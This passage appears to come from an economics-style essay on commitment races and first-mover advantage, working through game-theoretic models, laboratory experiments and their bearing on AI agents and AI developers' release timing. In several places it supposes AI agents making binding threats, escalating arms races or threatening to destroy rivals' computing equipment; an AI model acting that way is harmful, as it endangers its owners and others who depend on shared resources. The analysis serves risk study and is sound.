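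Free-riding among several incumbents may also be part of the explanation. Conlin and Kadiyali found that Texas hotels had fewer idle rooms in markets where ownership was more divided, which is consistent with free-riding. But the effect was small, and incumbents in Gilbert and Vives's model do not free-ride at all, so free-riding explains less than the fact that deterrence works only in a narrow range of markets.

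Antitrust law may also restrain firms. After the Alcoa judgment, a dominant company had reason to fear that courts would treat rapid expansion as evidence against it. The outcome of the DuPont case later made such expansion look safer. No study described here compares similar firms with and without the threat of prosecution, so the size of this effect is unknown. The law also makes evidence of deterrence harder to find, because it gives firms a reason to justify every new plant by expected growth.

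### Which of these restraints would hold for AI agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference. Of the reasons deterrence is rare, the narrow range of markets where it works seems most likely to carry over to agents, because that reason does not depend on factories. An agent gains from committing early only if its rival is close enough to indifferent that the commitment changes its decision. It gains nothing if it would have got its way anyway or if the rival will go ahead regardless. Agents that understand this should race to commit over some prizes but not others.

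The cost of committing is much less likely to restrain AI agents. In the drive-in example, going first costs an extra 20, which some firms will think is too much. Software that can adopt a binding rule in a moment may pay nothing extra to do so today instead of next year, and then even a small chance that a rival will commit first is a reason to act now. But a rule that costs nothing to adopt may also cost nothing to drop, so agents could make many more commitments than firms do while rivals believe fewer of them. Cost would stop restraining agents only if commitments were both cheap and hard to undo.

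Uncertainty should still make a sensible agent hesitate, because a rule adopted in ignorance can do as much harm as a plant built for customers who never arrive. But firms also face delays that agents may not. A hotel takes months to build, and Southwest announced its arrival at Dulles six months before its first flight. These delays gave rivals time to notice and the firm time to reconsider. If agents can commit in seconds, neither they nor their rivals will have that time unless someone designs a delay into the process.

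Agents would have less reason to choose alternatives to commitment if binding themselves took the fewest resources. Several agents that would all benefit from keeping another out could still free-ride, each leaving the others to commit. But free-riding offers no protection against early commitment when each agent is trying to secure something for itself, as in Chicken.

Antitrust law still applies when a company uses an agent to exclude its competitors, but it does much less to restrain an agent whose operator nobody can identify, or bargaining that no court recognises as a market. If firms seldom overbuild largely because they fear prosecution, judging such agents by firms' record would underestimate the risk they pose.

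## When a rival yields and when it fights back

In the earlier output market, moving first helped the leader because the follower cut production when the leader expanded. Other rivals match aggression with aggression. A shop may answer a competitor's price cut with its own, and a country may buy more weapons when its neighbour does. Against such a rival, an aggressive commitment provokes the fight it was meant to prevent. The leader does better by committing to restraint, and may do better still by letting the other side go first.

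### Strategic substitutes and complements

The standard terms for this difference come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; published in a journal in 1985). When one firm becomes more aggressive by lowering its price or raising its output, it changes its rival's marginal profit, meaning the extra profit the rival would get by becoming slightly more aggressive itself. If that marginal profit falls, the firms' actions are strategic substitutes, and the rival backs off. If it rises, the actions are strategic complements, and the rival becomes more aggressive too.

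In symbols, let Π*ᵢ* be a firm's profit, *xᵢ* its own action and *xⱼ* its rival's action. The test is the sign of

∂²Π*ᵢ* / ∂*xᵢ*∂*xⱼ*,

which is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. In the output market, a firm making *q* units against a rival's *r* earned *q* × (120 − *q* − *r*), so its marginal profit was 120 − 2*q* − *r*. Each extra unit from the rival lowers this by 1, which makes the outputs substitutes.

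Bulow and colleagues point out that a rival can respond either way whether firms compete on price or on output, so knowing which they compete on isn't enough to predict the response. Prices are complements when demand curves are straight lines. Outputs can be complements too, as in the earlier market where customers spent 3,600 in total whatever the price.

### A market in which it pays to follow

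Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and production costs nothing. Each firm's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. A firm charging *p* against a rival's *r* therefore earns

*p* × (12 − 2*p* + *r*).

A firm's marginal profit from raising its price *p* is 12 − 4*p* + *r*, where *r* is the rival's price. This increases with *r*, so the prices are strategic complements. The firm's best response is *p* = 3 + *r*/4, which means it cuts its price by 0.25 when the rival cuts by 1.

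If the firms choose their prices at the same time, each charges 4. A leader that charges *p* knows that the follower will charge 3 + *p*/4, so the leader earns *p* × (15 − 1.75*p*), which is largest when *p* is about 4.29. The last row of the table shows a leader that behaves aggressively instead.

| Prices | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4, chosen together | 32 | 32 |
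| 4.29 by the leader, 4.07 by the follower | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| 3 by the leader, 3.75 by the follower | 29.25 | 28.13 |

The best commitment here is to a higher price. Both firms gain from it, at their customers' expense. But the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader, so each firm would rather wait for the other to commit.

van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, give a short argument for why this happens when the firms are identical. The follower could copy the leader's price, and both would then earn about 33.06. It prefers to charge slightly less, so it must earn at least that much. But by undercutting the leader it takes some of the leader's customers, so the leader earns less than 33.06. The leader still does better than if both had moved together, because it could always have committed to 4. They credit the general finding to several economists,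 including Esther Gal-Or, who published on it in 1985.

von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that when two identical firms compete under fairly ordinary conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved at once. In the output market, the follower earned 900 instead of the 1,600 it would have earned if both had moved at once, and in the price market it does best of all. A firm therefore has a strong reason to fear coming second in markets like the output market, but none in markets like the price market.

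A large difference in costs can change this. Amir and Stepanova (2006), in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, showed that a firm with a big enough cost advantage earns more by leading than by following, even when the firms compete on price. If the rival in the example had to pay 8 for each unit, the firm with no costs would earn 51.57 by leading and 51.44 by following. That gain is tiny, and the rival is barely in the market at that cost, so in this example leading is better only when the cost advantage is extreme.

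Private information can produce the opposite exception, in which a leader does worse than a follower even though the firms compete on output. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), the leader's output reveals what the leader knows about demand. The leader therefore produces less to make demand look weak, much as the low-cost incumbent distorted its price to reveal its costs. The follower accounts for this and still learns what the leader knows. Gal-Or found that the follower earns more than the leader in a wide range of cases. An AI agent that commits first may also reveal what it knows about the value of a prize.

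### Investing to look tough or mild

Firms often commit themselves by investing, as Dixit's incumbent did when it built its plant. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) shows when a firm should invest more, or less, than it would if its rival could not see the investment. This depends partly on whether the investment would make the firm tougher or milder once competition begins.

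| The firm's aim | Investment that makes it tougher | Investment that makes it milder |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rival out | Overinvest | Underinvest |
| Live with a rival that yields (substitutes) | Overinvest | Underinvest |
| Live with a rival that fights back (complements) | Underinvest | Overinvest |

A firm that wants to keep a rival out should look tough however the rival would respond after entering, because only the rival's expected profit matters. If the firm accepts that the rival will be in the market, it has to consider how the rival will respond. Bulow and colleagues explain that earlier studies always favoured excess capacity because they looked only at a potential entrant's total profit. Against an established rival whose actions are strategic complements, meaning that it responds to aggression with aggression, a firm should invest less than it otherwise would.

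When firms compete on price, a rival's response can make an investment unprofitable. Suppose one firm pays 1 for each unit it makes and could cut this to zero by spending 7.3 on better equipment. If its rival's price stayed the same, the firm's profit before paying for the equipment would rise by about 7.6, so the purchase would be worthwhile. But the firm would charge less once its costs fell, and its rival would respond by charging less too. The gain would then be about 7.0, which is less than the equipment costs, so the firm should keep its old equipment.

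Now suppose the rival has not yet entered and must pay a fixed cost of 33 to do so. Excluding that cost, it would earn about 34.2 against a firm with the old equipment but only 32 against one with the new. The firm should now buy the new equipment, because doing so keeps the rival out. In Dixit's market, by contrast, extra capacity was profitable even when the incumbent expected entry, because the rival yielded.

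Advertising can make a firm less willing to fight over price. If it wins the firm loyal customers, a price cut to attract anyone else also reduces what the loyal ones pay. A firm that expects to share the market may therefore advertise more, to encourage its rival to keep prices high too, but a firm that wants to keep the rival out should advertise less. In notes on the paper, Rasmusen (2001) observes that the argument depends on the unstated assumption that the rival's later advertising can't reach customers the incumbent has already won. The drug makers that stopped promoting their products before generic entry also underinvested to deter rivals, though for a different reason.

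### Prices and weapons

*Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) classifies games by whether a rival's action does harm and, separately, by how a player responds to it. Together, these determine what a leader should commit to. The paper's examples include public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them.

| Each side chooses | More of it by one side | The other side responds with | A leader commits to |
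|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Harms the other | Less | More |
| Price | Helps the other | More | More |
| Contribution to a public good | Helps the other | Less | Less |
| Weapons, between enemies | Harms the other | More | Less |

If a rival responds to the leader doing more by doing less, the leader has the advantage and the rival ends up worse off than if both had moved at once. If the rival responds by doing more too, it ends up better off. A commitment to do little can therefore be selfish or conciliatory. An agent that visibly commits to contributing little to a shared security system leaves others to pay for it, while one that visibly limits its weapons gives its enemy a reason to buy fewer.

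For agents that set prices, an aggressive first move usually means a price cut, and competitors are likely to retaliate by cutting theirs. An agent that expected them to give up customers without retaliating would make the same mistake as the leader that charged 3 and earned 29.25 when it could have earned 32. Customers would benefit from this mistake, but they would lose if the agent understood the market and led prices upward, which is why van Damme and Hurkens mention price leadership as a possible concern for competition authorities. An aggressive cut makes more sense if the competitor is already so close to leaving the market that lower prices would drive it out.

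Misjudging a rival is more dangerous when the agents are arming. Suppose each of two rival agents wants 3 weapons, plus half as many as the other has. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the number it wants and the number it has, plus 4.5 for each weapon the other has.

| Weapons | Leader's costs | Follower's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6, chosen together | 27 | 27 |
| 4 by the leader, 5 by the follower | 24.75 | 18 |
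| 7 by the leader, 6.5 by the follower | 29.81 | 31.50 |

The leader does best by committing to 4 weapons. But if it wrongly expects its enemy to give up half a weapon for each one it adds, it will expect that committing to 7 would reduce the enemy's weapons to 5.5 and its own costs to 26.31. Instead, the enemy increases its weapons to 6.5, and the leader's costs rise to 29.81. If the leader concludes that it wasn't tough enough and adds more weapons, the two sides are escalating.

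### Claims on a shared resource

When AI agents compete for a shared resource, a rival may yield or fight back, depending on which agent is stronger. Suppose two agents want a block of computing time worth 100 to each. Both spend money to support their claims, neither gets the money back, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If they choose at the same time, each spends 25 and gains 25 on average. If one first commits to spending 36, the other spends 24, only 1 less than before. The leader's average gain falls to 24 and the follower's to 16.

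Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, attribute the general result to a 1987 paper by Dixit. When the prize is fixed and the rivals are equal, neither gains by committing to spend slightly more or less than it would if they chose at the same time. When they are unequal, the weaker one spends less in response to a rival's higher spending, while the stronger one spends more.

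In the example, suppose one agent's money is four times as effective as the other's. If they choose at the same time, both spend 16. The stronger agent wins 80% of the time, and the average gain is 64 for the stronger agent and 4 for the weaker one. If the stronger agent first commits to 25, the weaker one can't gain by spending anything, so it gives up and the stronger agent gains 75.

If the weaker agent commits to 25 instead, the stronger one raises its spending to 18.75, and the weaker agent gains nothing on average. It would do better to commit to only 4. The stronger agent would then cut its spending to 9, and the weaker one would gain 6 on average, despite winning only one time in ten.

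The risk is that an agent misjudges its own strength. If each agent thinks it is the stronger one and commits to 25 before seeing the other's move, the weaker agent loses 5 on average and the stronger one gains only 55. This can happen even if both agents understand how contests work in general.

A contest can also shrink the prize. In one case that Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi discuss, each side can use its resources either for joint production or for fighting over what they produce. When one side moves resources into fighting, the other side's productive work is worth less, so it has less to lose by fighting too. Their efforts to fight are then complements, meaning that each side fights more when the other does, and a leader gains by committing to fight less. AI agents that need one another's work to make a shared resource valuable would have the same reason to fight less.

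### Demands in a negotiation

In a negotiation, a rival may respond to a demand by conceding or by making a hostile move of its own. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* uses two simple games to apply the distinction between substitutes and complements to such conflicts. In one of them, Chicken, the more likely one driver is to drive on, the less reason the other has to, so toughness makes the other side back down.

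The other game is the stag hunt, in which each side would rather keep the peace but fears being caught unprepared. Suppose two neighbours get 4 each if neither attacks and 2 each if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Attacking leaves a neighbour 1 worse off if the other stays peaceful but 2 better off if the other attacks, so each will attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one third. A show of toughness that raises this estimate from 20% to 40% would start a fight that neither side wanted.

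In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) model two players who share a resource and can each challenge the existing division. A challenge commits a player to start a conflict unless the other concedes. In the published version, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) find that if conflict does the players little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, their actions are complements, meaning that each is more inclined to challenge when it expects the other to. Otherwise their actions are substitutes, and that expectation makes each less inclined to challenge. An agent making a demand has to work out which case applies.

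By this account, a rival is likely to back down when a breakdown would badly hurt both sides. It is more likely to respond with its own challenge if it can easily deal with someone else or could profit by acting first. An agent that predicts its rival's response from monetary payoffs may still be wrong if the rival resents unfairness, like the people who reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game.

Making conflict more damaging does not necessarily make agents more careful with their demands. In the 2016 draft, it leads the players to challenge each other more, because challenges become more profitable. In the 2020 version, as conflict becomes more damaging, it becomes more likely in some ranges and less likely in others. More damaging conflict can therefore turn a rival that would have fought back into one that would yield, which gives the agent more reason to threaten it.

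An agent can also err by being too gentle. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, models an outsider who sends a public message to influence the two sides of a conflict. If each side's aggression encourages the other's (strategic complements), an aggressive outsider can make both sides more aggressive. If each side's aggression discourages the other's (strategic substitutes), as in Chicken, a peaceful outsider's message makes one side more peaceful and the other more aggressive. An agent that publicly gives ground to calm a dispute resembling Chicken may therefore encourage its rival to demand more.

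An agent unsure which kind of dispute it is in could test its rival's response with a small demand that it can withdraw. The test takes time and leaves the agent uncommitted while it waits, so an agent that fears its rival will commit first may skip it.

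## Who commits first when each side chooses its moment

If an agent fears that its rival will commit first, it has to decide when to commit as well as what to commit to. When each side chooses when to commit, both may commit early, both may wait, or one may rush to commit and accept a large loss to be sure of going first.

### Lead or wait

The standard model comes from *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky 1988; journal version 1990). Two firms have two periods to choose their outputs. A firm can commit to an output in the first period, without seeing what its rival is doing, or wait. If it waits, it learns whether the rival has committed, and to how much, before choosing its own output in the second period.

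In the earlier output market, the price was 120 minus total output and production cost nothing. Suppose each firm can either fix 60 units early or wait. The table gives firm A's profit first.

| | B fixes 60 early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes 60 early | 0, 0 | 1,800, 900 |
| A waits | 900, 1,800 | 1,600, 1,600 |

A gains 200 by leading if B waits, but loses 900 by leading if B also leads. As in Chicken, there are two equilibria, each with a single leader, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

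In a third equilibrium, each firm decides at random. If B leads with probability *p*, A is indifferent between leading and waiting when

(1 − *p*) × 1,800 = *p* × 900 + (1 − *p*) × 1,600,

which gives *p* = 2/11, or about 18%. Both firms then wait about 67% of the time, one leads about 30% of the time, and both lead about 3.3% of the time. Each expects to earn about 1,473, which is 127 less than the 1,600 it would earn if neither could commit early. The chance to commit leaves both firms worse off. More than half of this loss comes from rounds in which one firm leads successfully, because the two firms then earn 2,700 between them instead of 3,200.

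### Commitments that can vary in size

A firm that can choose any output can protect itself against a clash by committing to less than 60. If each firm leads with probability 2/11, the best early output is 52. A leader producing 52 earns 1,768 if its rival waits, slightly less than the 1,800 it would earn by producing 60. If both firms commit to 52, each earns 832, whereas both would earn nothing at 60. Leading now earns 1,598 on average and waiting 1,519, so each firm would want to lead more often. As leading becomes more common, firms reduce their early outputs further, until both always lead and produce 40, the same output as if they had moved simultaneously.

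Hamilton and Slutsky also found this equilibrium but considered it less plausible than the two with a single leader. A firm never loses by waiting instead of fixing 40 early, and it gains if its rival does something unexpected.

Leading may also carry a small cost of its own, such as the cost of storing goods made early. Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009), in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, showed that there is then exactly one equilibrium in which the firms choose their timing at random. Their formulas give these results for the market above:

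| Cost of leading | Chance that each firm leads | Early output | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 41 | 1,560 |
| 15.63 | 50% | 45 | 1,503 |
| 56.25 | 25% | 50 | 1,506 |
| 200 or more | 0% | none | 1,600 |

The race to lead stops when the cost of leading reaches 200, the most a firm can gain by leading against a rival that waits. At lower costs, firms still lose something on average, but the worst outcome is much milder than when 60 was the only early option. If both firms lead with 45, each earns 1,350 before that cost.

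An AI agent that can scale down its demand has similar protection, but not if it can only make an all-or-nothing commitment, like discarding a steering wheel. Early commitment also becomes more common with more rivals. According to Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, the economist Toshihiro Matsumura found in 1998 that at most one firm waits when Hamilton and Slutsky's game has several firms.

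### Which firm should lead

If the firms differ, their differences may determine which one leads. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) models two firms, one with lower costs than the other. Each has to weigh the gain from leading alone against the loss if both lead. Schelling had pointed out this trade-off but had not solved the game.

Suppose one firm in the output market still pays nothing for each unit and the other pays 12. The low-cost firm's best commitment is 66 units, and the high-cost firm's is 48.

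| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leads alone | 2,178 | 1,152 |
| Both wait | 1,936 | 1,024 |
| Follows | 1,296 | 441 |
| Both lead | 396 | −288 |

The low-cost firm gains 242 by leading if its rival waits and loses 900 if its rival leads too, so it does better to lead if it thinks the chance of its rival leading is below about 21%. For the high-cost firm, the limit is about 15%. Because the low-cost firm can tolerate more doubt about its rival, the equilibrium in which it leads is the safer one for the pair to expect, which game theorists call risk-dominant. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that the low-cost firm also leads in the risk-dominant equilibrium when firms can choose any output.

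In earlier models, other differences decide which firm leads. A firm that doesn't mind risk may lead against one that does, and a firm may also lead if it knows more about demand than its rival. Two AI agents that reason this way might avoid a clash without communicating, but each would need a fairly accurate picture of the other's costs and attitude to risk, and a rival has an obvious reason to misrepresent both.

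### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues tested Hamilton and Slutsky's game on 70 students at Humboldt University in Berlin in November 1998. They scaled the output market down to one fifth of its size. In theory, a leader produces 12 and earns 72, a follower produces 6 and earns 36, and firms that move together each produce 8 and earn 64. Thirty students played 30 rounds and could choose any whole number from 3 to 15. The other 40 played 10 rounds and could choose only 6, 8 or 12. The experimenters paired players at random in every round so that nobody could build a reputation with a particular rival.

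The table shows how the rounds ended. "Aggressively" means with an early output of 10 or 12.

| Outcome | 13 possible outputs | 3 possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 8 | 14.4% | 45% |
| One leads aggressively and the other gives way | 5.4% | 5% |
| One leads aggressively and the other retaliates | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Both commit early to 8 or more, at least one of them aggressively | 10.8% | 4.5% |
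| Both hold back, which raises the price | 5.6% | 5% |
| One holds back and the other does not | 11.9% | 27.5% |
| Other | 42.2% | 4.5% |

Hamilton and Slutsky expected one firm to lead and the other to follow, but this happened in only about one round in twenty. In the random-timing equilibrium of the simpler version, players would commit early to 12 in 18% of their decisions. The actual players did so in 9.5%, and no pair ever committed to 12 together.

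Players had good reason to avoid leading aggressively, because most followers in the simpler version gave up profit to punish a leader who had already committed. On 27 occasions, a player led with 12 against someone who had waited. Only ten of the followers gave way by producing 6. Fourteen produced 8, which reduced their own profit from 36 to 32 and the leader's from 72 to 48. Three matched the leader's 12, which left both players with no profit.

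Followers also became less forgiving. Half retaliated in the first five rounds, and 11 out of 15 did in the last five. Over the whole session, committing to 12 earned 51.8 on average, compared with 61.3 for committing to 8 and 62.6 for waiting.

The longer version shows the same change. In the first 15 rounds, followers reduced their output by only about 0.15 units for each extra unit the leader produced, although the best response was a reduction of 0.5. In the last 15, they raised it by 0.44, so they were rewarding restraint as well as punishing aggression. Experienced players thus treated outputs as strategic complements, even though the market's payoffs made them substitutes. In one of the three sessions, however, followers began close to their best response and ended up producing about 8 units whatever the leader did.

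Leaders learned from this retaliation. One player committed to an output of 12 early in the session but produced 8 in each of the last ten rounds. Followers retaliated less harshly against high outputs in an earlier experiment, where Huck and colleagues assigned the roles. Perhaps people resent a lead more when a rival chose to take it than when the rival got it by chance, though the comparison does not establish this.

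### Unequal costs and announced timing

The students in Berlin had identical costs, so they had no obvious way to agree on a leader. In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn’t*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave one firm in each pair lower costs, as in van Damme and Hurkens's model. The low-cost firm led in 94 of 300 rounds and the high-cost firm in 53. Both moved early in 107 rounds and both waited in 46. Low-cost players committed early more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

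Even when low-cost players committed early, they rarely used the advantage. They produced 9 units on average, the same as if both firms had moved together, and chose the predicted 13 in only 16 of 201 cases. Followers mostly gave their best response this time and punished only the highest outputs, and only slightly, so fear of retaliation explains less here. The stakes were also low, since when both players moved early, either would have earned only about 12.5%, or 35 pence, more by waiting.

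Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, removed the risk of accidental clashes. Each player first announced a period for production and learned the rival's choice before choosing an output. Announcing the early period is then better whatever the rival does, at least if followers produce less in response to a leader. Yet among players who met a new partner each round, 28% chose the late period in the last ten of 30 rounds. Players who kept the same partner chose it about half the time throughout. By the end, they earned more when they chose the late period than when they chose the early one, because pairs who both moved late tended to restrict output together.

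### Why so few people led

Santos-Pinto (2008), in *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets*, explains most of these results by assuming that people dislike unequal payoffs. In the simpler Berlin game, a follower that gives way earns 36 less than the leader. Producing 8 instead reduces the gap to 16 but lowers the follower's profit by 4, so it prefers to retaliate if it would give up more than 0.2 in profit to close the gap by one unit. It will match the leader's 12, and earn nothing, only if it would give up more than 2 per unit.

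Santos-Pinto shows that when this dislike is strong enough on both sides, the equilibria with a single leader disappear. In the equilibria that remain, both firms produce the same amount, which can range from joint restraint to joint overproduction. This fits the variety in the data but does not explain why so many players waited.

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, explain the waiting by supposing that people think only a few steps ahead. The least strategic players choose at random. Players who think one step ahead expect everyone else to do this, so they wait in order to respond to the rival's choice. Players who think two steps ahead expect many rivals to wait, so they commit first, but they choose less than 12 in case the rival has committed at random. This model matches two features of the longer Berlin game,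 in which 39% of decisions were to wait and players who moved early often chose 10.

Limited reasoning explains the retaliation less well. Players in this model punish a leader only by mistake, and mistakes should become rarer with practice, but the Berlin players punished more as they gained experience.

These results count against the step in Kokotajlo's argument that relies on followers giving way. But the players in Berlin learned about retaliation over many rounds. An agent making a single, irreversible commitment would have to know in advance that its rival would retaliate. And a follower that cares only about its own payoff would give way where most of these students did not, restoring the leader's advantage.

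### A race that uses up the prize

In Hamilton and Slutsky's model, firms can clash because neither sees the other's early move. If firms can move at any time and see each other's moves immediately, they can avoid clashing but still lose a great deal by hurrying. Fudenberg and Tirole studied such a race in 1985 between two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology.

As before, the leader's plant is worth 1,800 and the follower's 900. Suppose the leader also loses 100 for each month it builds before the best date. A firm sure of leading would wait for that date and earn 1,800. But its rival would rather build a month early and earn 1,700 than follow and earn 900. Foreseeing this, the firm would build two months early, and the same reasoning continues until the leader builds nine months early and earns 900, the same as the follower. Together they then earn 1,800, instead of the 2,700 they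 would earn if the leader built on the best date.

Competition makes the firms act too early and leaves leading worth no more than following, as Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) summarise the result in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt the technology together at a late date. That would not happen in this example, because a firm that built just before the best date would earn almost 1,800, while two firms that built together would earn 1,600 each.

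The firms can lose even more if they race repeatedly. Riordan and Salant (1994) considered two firms that keep adopting better technologies and compete on price between adoptions. They found that one firm makes every adoption, but so early that its total profit over time is zero. This need not happen when firms compete on output.

The main disadvantage of committing quickly is that an AI agent does less thinking first, and it has no reason to cut that thinking so short that it would do better by letting the other side commit first.

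### Waiting for someone else to go first

When the follower earns more, as in the earlier price market, agents may act too late instead. In Dai and colleagues' model of two firms that can enter a new market, the second to enter pays less because it learns from the first one's mistakes. They cite the ulcer drug Zantac as a well-known successful second mover.

Suppose the first firm to enter a market pays 100 and the second pays 60. The second follows immediately, and each then earns 15 a year. A firm that waits a year forgoes 15 in earnings but collects 5 in interest on the 100, so it gives up 10. It saves 40 if its rival enters first during that year. A firm therefore prefers to wait if it thinks the chance of this is above one in four, prefers to enter if it thinks the chance is lower, and is indifferent at exactly one in four. In the equilibrium where the firms behave alike, each enters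 at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the market stays empty for two years on average.

In the race, firms hurried until leading was worth no more than following. Here they delay, which uses up the whole benefit of coming second, so following is worth no more, on average, than going first at the start would have been. Dai and colleagues also let market profits vary unpredictably, which gives both firms another reason to wait, and they find large losses from delay.

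An experiment on price competition suggests that people do get stuck waiting for each other to move. In the game tested in *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019), a firm in theory earns the most by following, but it still earns more by leading than when both firms move at once. The low-cost firm was the natural leader. Among players who met a new partner each round, it led in only 23% of rounds, and both firms waited in 61%. When players kept the same partner, the low-cost firm led in 44% of rounds. Waiting cost little in practice, because those who led usually set prices close to what they would have charged anyway.

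### AI developers deciding when to release

Racing and waiting can both occur in the same industry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two AI developers, each with a new product that may be unsafe. A developer can release its product now, or test it first and decide later. An early release gains customers who tend to stay, but if the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster. The developer is then partly liable for the disaster and withdraws the product.

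Suppose there is a 55% chance that both products are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe. Serving the whole market with a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, and a disaster costs 100. If both developers release now, they share the gains and losses equally. Testing is perfect, so a developer that waits never releases an unsafe product. If only one developer releases now and its product is safe, it keeps most of the market in the second period. The table shows how the result depends on the share it keeps.

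| Share the early developer keeps | Both release now | One releases now, the other waits | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.5 each | 26 and 9 | 22.5 each | Both release |
| 70% | 17.5 each | 21.5 and 13.5 | 22.5 each | Both release, or both wait |
| 60% | 17.5 each | 17 and 18 | 22.5 each | Both wait |

Both developers would always do better if both waited. At 80%, however, each prefers to release now whatever the other does, and Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. At 70%, a developer would wait if it trusted its rival to wait too, and releases only for fear of missing out. This is the stag hunt, in which each neighbour attacked only because it feared attack.

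Similar products make the race more likely when testing is good. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so a developer that waits will probably face a rival in the second period, which makes getting in first worth more. If the two products' risks were independent, keeping 80% of the market would no longer be enough to make early release the better choice regardless of what the rival did, and the developers would be in the same position as those in the 70% row.

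Poor testing can produce the opposite problem. Suppose that testing catches only 70% of unsafe products, that there is a 63% chance that both developers' products are unsafe, and that an early developer would keep 60% of the market. If both released now, each would earn 5.5. But if only one released, it would lose 3.8 on average, while the other would learn from the result and earn 14.8. So both wait, and each earns about 2.4. As the chance of disaster rises further, waiting also becomes the best joint choice.

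This kind of delay is bad for the developers but not necessarily for the public, which bears any harm beyond what the developers pay for. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is usually best if neither releases early. They suggest setting liability to reflect both that harm and the benefits to consumers. They also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, or regulating directly where that isn't possible. They do not estimate the size of the advantage or the risk for real developers, so the model cannot show which problem the industry has.

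An AI agent deciding when to bind itself faces a choice similar to the developer's in this model, between acting before its rival and learning more, although a release isn't binding because the developer can withdraw the product. Waiting gives the agent more time to think, and it could also learn by watching the rival's commitment go wrong, an advantage that Kokotajlo's argument leaves out. It would learn most from a rival built on the same underlying model, since the two would probably have the same flaws. But if the rival's commitment succeeds, the rival may take the prize before the agent acts.

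### Who gains from a clash

The firms in these models lose when they clash, but their customers do not. Economists measure buyers' gain as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In the output market, the results are:

| Outputs | Price | Buyers' gain | Both firms' profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 60 and 30 | 30 | 4,050 | 2,700 | 6,750 |
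| 60 and 60 | 0 | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto's figures for the smaller Berlin market show the same rise between the first two rows. The total is highest when both firms commit to 60, because the price falls to the cost of production and buyers gain more than the firms lose. A government that cared equally about everyone would have no reason to prevent this clash and might reasonably object if the firms agreed to avoid it.

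This benefit exists only because the firms fight by selling more. When two drivers crash in Chicken, each loses 10 and nobody gains. If two AI agents carry out threats to destroy each other's computing equipment, they harm their owners and anyone who depended on the equipment.

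## Commitments that are unseen, ignored or reversible

The house buyer's bet worked because the seller saw it, took it into account and knew that it was final. Economists have worked out what happens when each condition fails. Some failures remove the advantage of committing first, and therefore the reason to race to commit.

### When the follower may misread the leader

Suppose the leader in the output market can make only 60 or 40 units, and the follower only 30 or 40. The leader's profit comes first in each pair.

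| | Follower makes 30 | Follower makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes 60 | 1,800, 900 | 1,200, 800 |
| Leader makes 40 | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |

A follower that can see the leader's output makes 30 if the leader makes 60, and 40 if the leader makes 40, so the leader makes 60 and earns 1,800. If the firms choose at the same time, the leader earns more by making 40 than 60 whether the follower makes 30 or 40, so both make 40.

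Suppose the follower sees the leader's output through an instrument that is wrong one time in a hundred. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even this small error eliminates the first-mover advantage. He considers only pure-strategy equilibria, in which neither side chooses at random. If the follower is certain that the leader will make 60, it treats a reading of 40 as a mistake and makes 30 anyway. But then the leader would rather make 40 and earn 2,000, so the follower would be wrong. If the follower is certain that the leader will make 40, it treats a reading of 60 as a mistake and makes 40. The leader's best response is then 40, as the follower expected. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is the one in which both make 40, just as they would if they moved at the same time.

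An error rate of one in a million would give the same result. The follower is already certain of what the leader did, so it ignores even a very accurate instrument. Most replies to Bagwell challenge that certainty.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. The example also has an equilibrium in which the leader makes 60 units 99% of the time and 40 units 1% of the time. A reading of 40 is then as likely to be a misread 60 as a true 40, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. After a reading of 40, the follower is indifferent and makes 30 units about 49% of the time. After a reading of 60, it always makes 30. The leader earns about 1,797, almost as much as with a perfect instrument.

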